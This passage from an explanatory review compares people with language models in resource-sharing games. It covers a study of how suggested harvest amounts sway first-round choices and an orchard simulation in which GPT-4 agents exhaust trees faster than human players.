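The human results come from *Defaults* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 412 people in groups of four. In the first round, people took 14.4 tokens on average with no suggestion, 12.9 when the suggested number was 11, and 19.8 when it was 23. The cooperative suggestion of 11 lowered the average harvest by 1.5 tokens for people and 5.5 for models, while the selfish suggestion of 23 raised it by 5.4 for people and 3.3 for models.

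These averages cover seven very different models, and the size of the effect depends heavily on wording. The comparison also covers only the first decision, because the models made one choice while people played ten rounds. People who were given a suggestion saw it in the first five rounds, and afterwards harvested about as much as people who had never seen one. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models, so those models might follow suggestions less when they can work through the payoffs.

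The human experiment also measured prosocial preferences by asking participants, before the game, to divide money with another person. The high default mainly increased harvests among the more cooperative participants, and the low default mainly reduced harvests among the more selfish. A default can therefore weaken the link between people's preferences and their harvests. The experiment with models did not vary group size, visibility or concern for others.

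### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared people with agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated orchard. Players moved around collecting apples from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more remained on a tree, but a tree disappeared for good if someone took its last apple. The researchers also added a computer player that always overharvested, and they removed some apples at random during the game.

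People left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, whether or not players could communicate. The agents usually exhausted the orchard in fewer than 250 time steps. In a later test that only people played, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, about 60 percent of the trees survived. People seem to have left the last apples on a tree alone, while the agents often took them.

Communication helped the agents more than it helped people, who already did well without it. Even with communication, the agents did worse than people. The experiment doesn't show whether group size, identity or concern for others would affect people and models differently.

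The gap may also come partly from the fact that people watched the orchard on a screen, whereas the agents received a written description that a program generated from the same view. The only model tested was GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so newer models may do better. In the main paper, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many players were in each group, which makes it hard to judge how precise the results are.

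People and agents both used their messages mostly to share information about the orchard, and rarely to propose a joint plan or confirm an agreement. People asked more questions, while agents more often announced what they were about to do.
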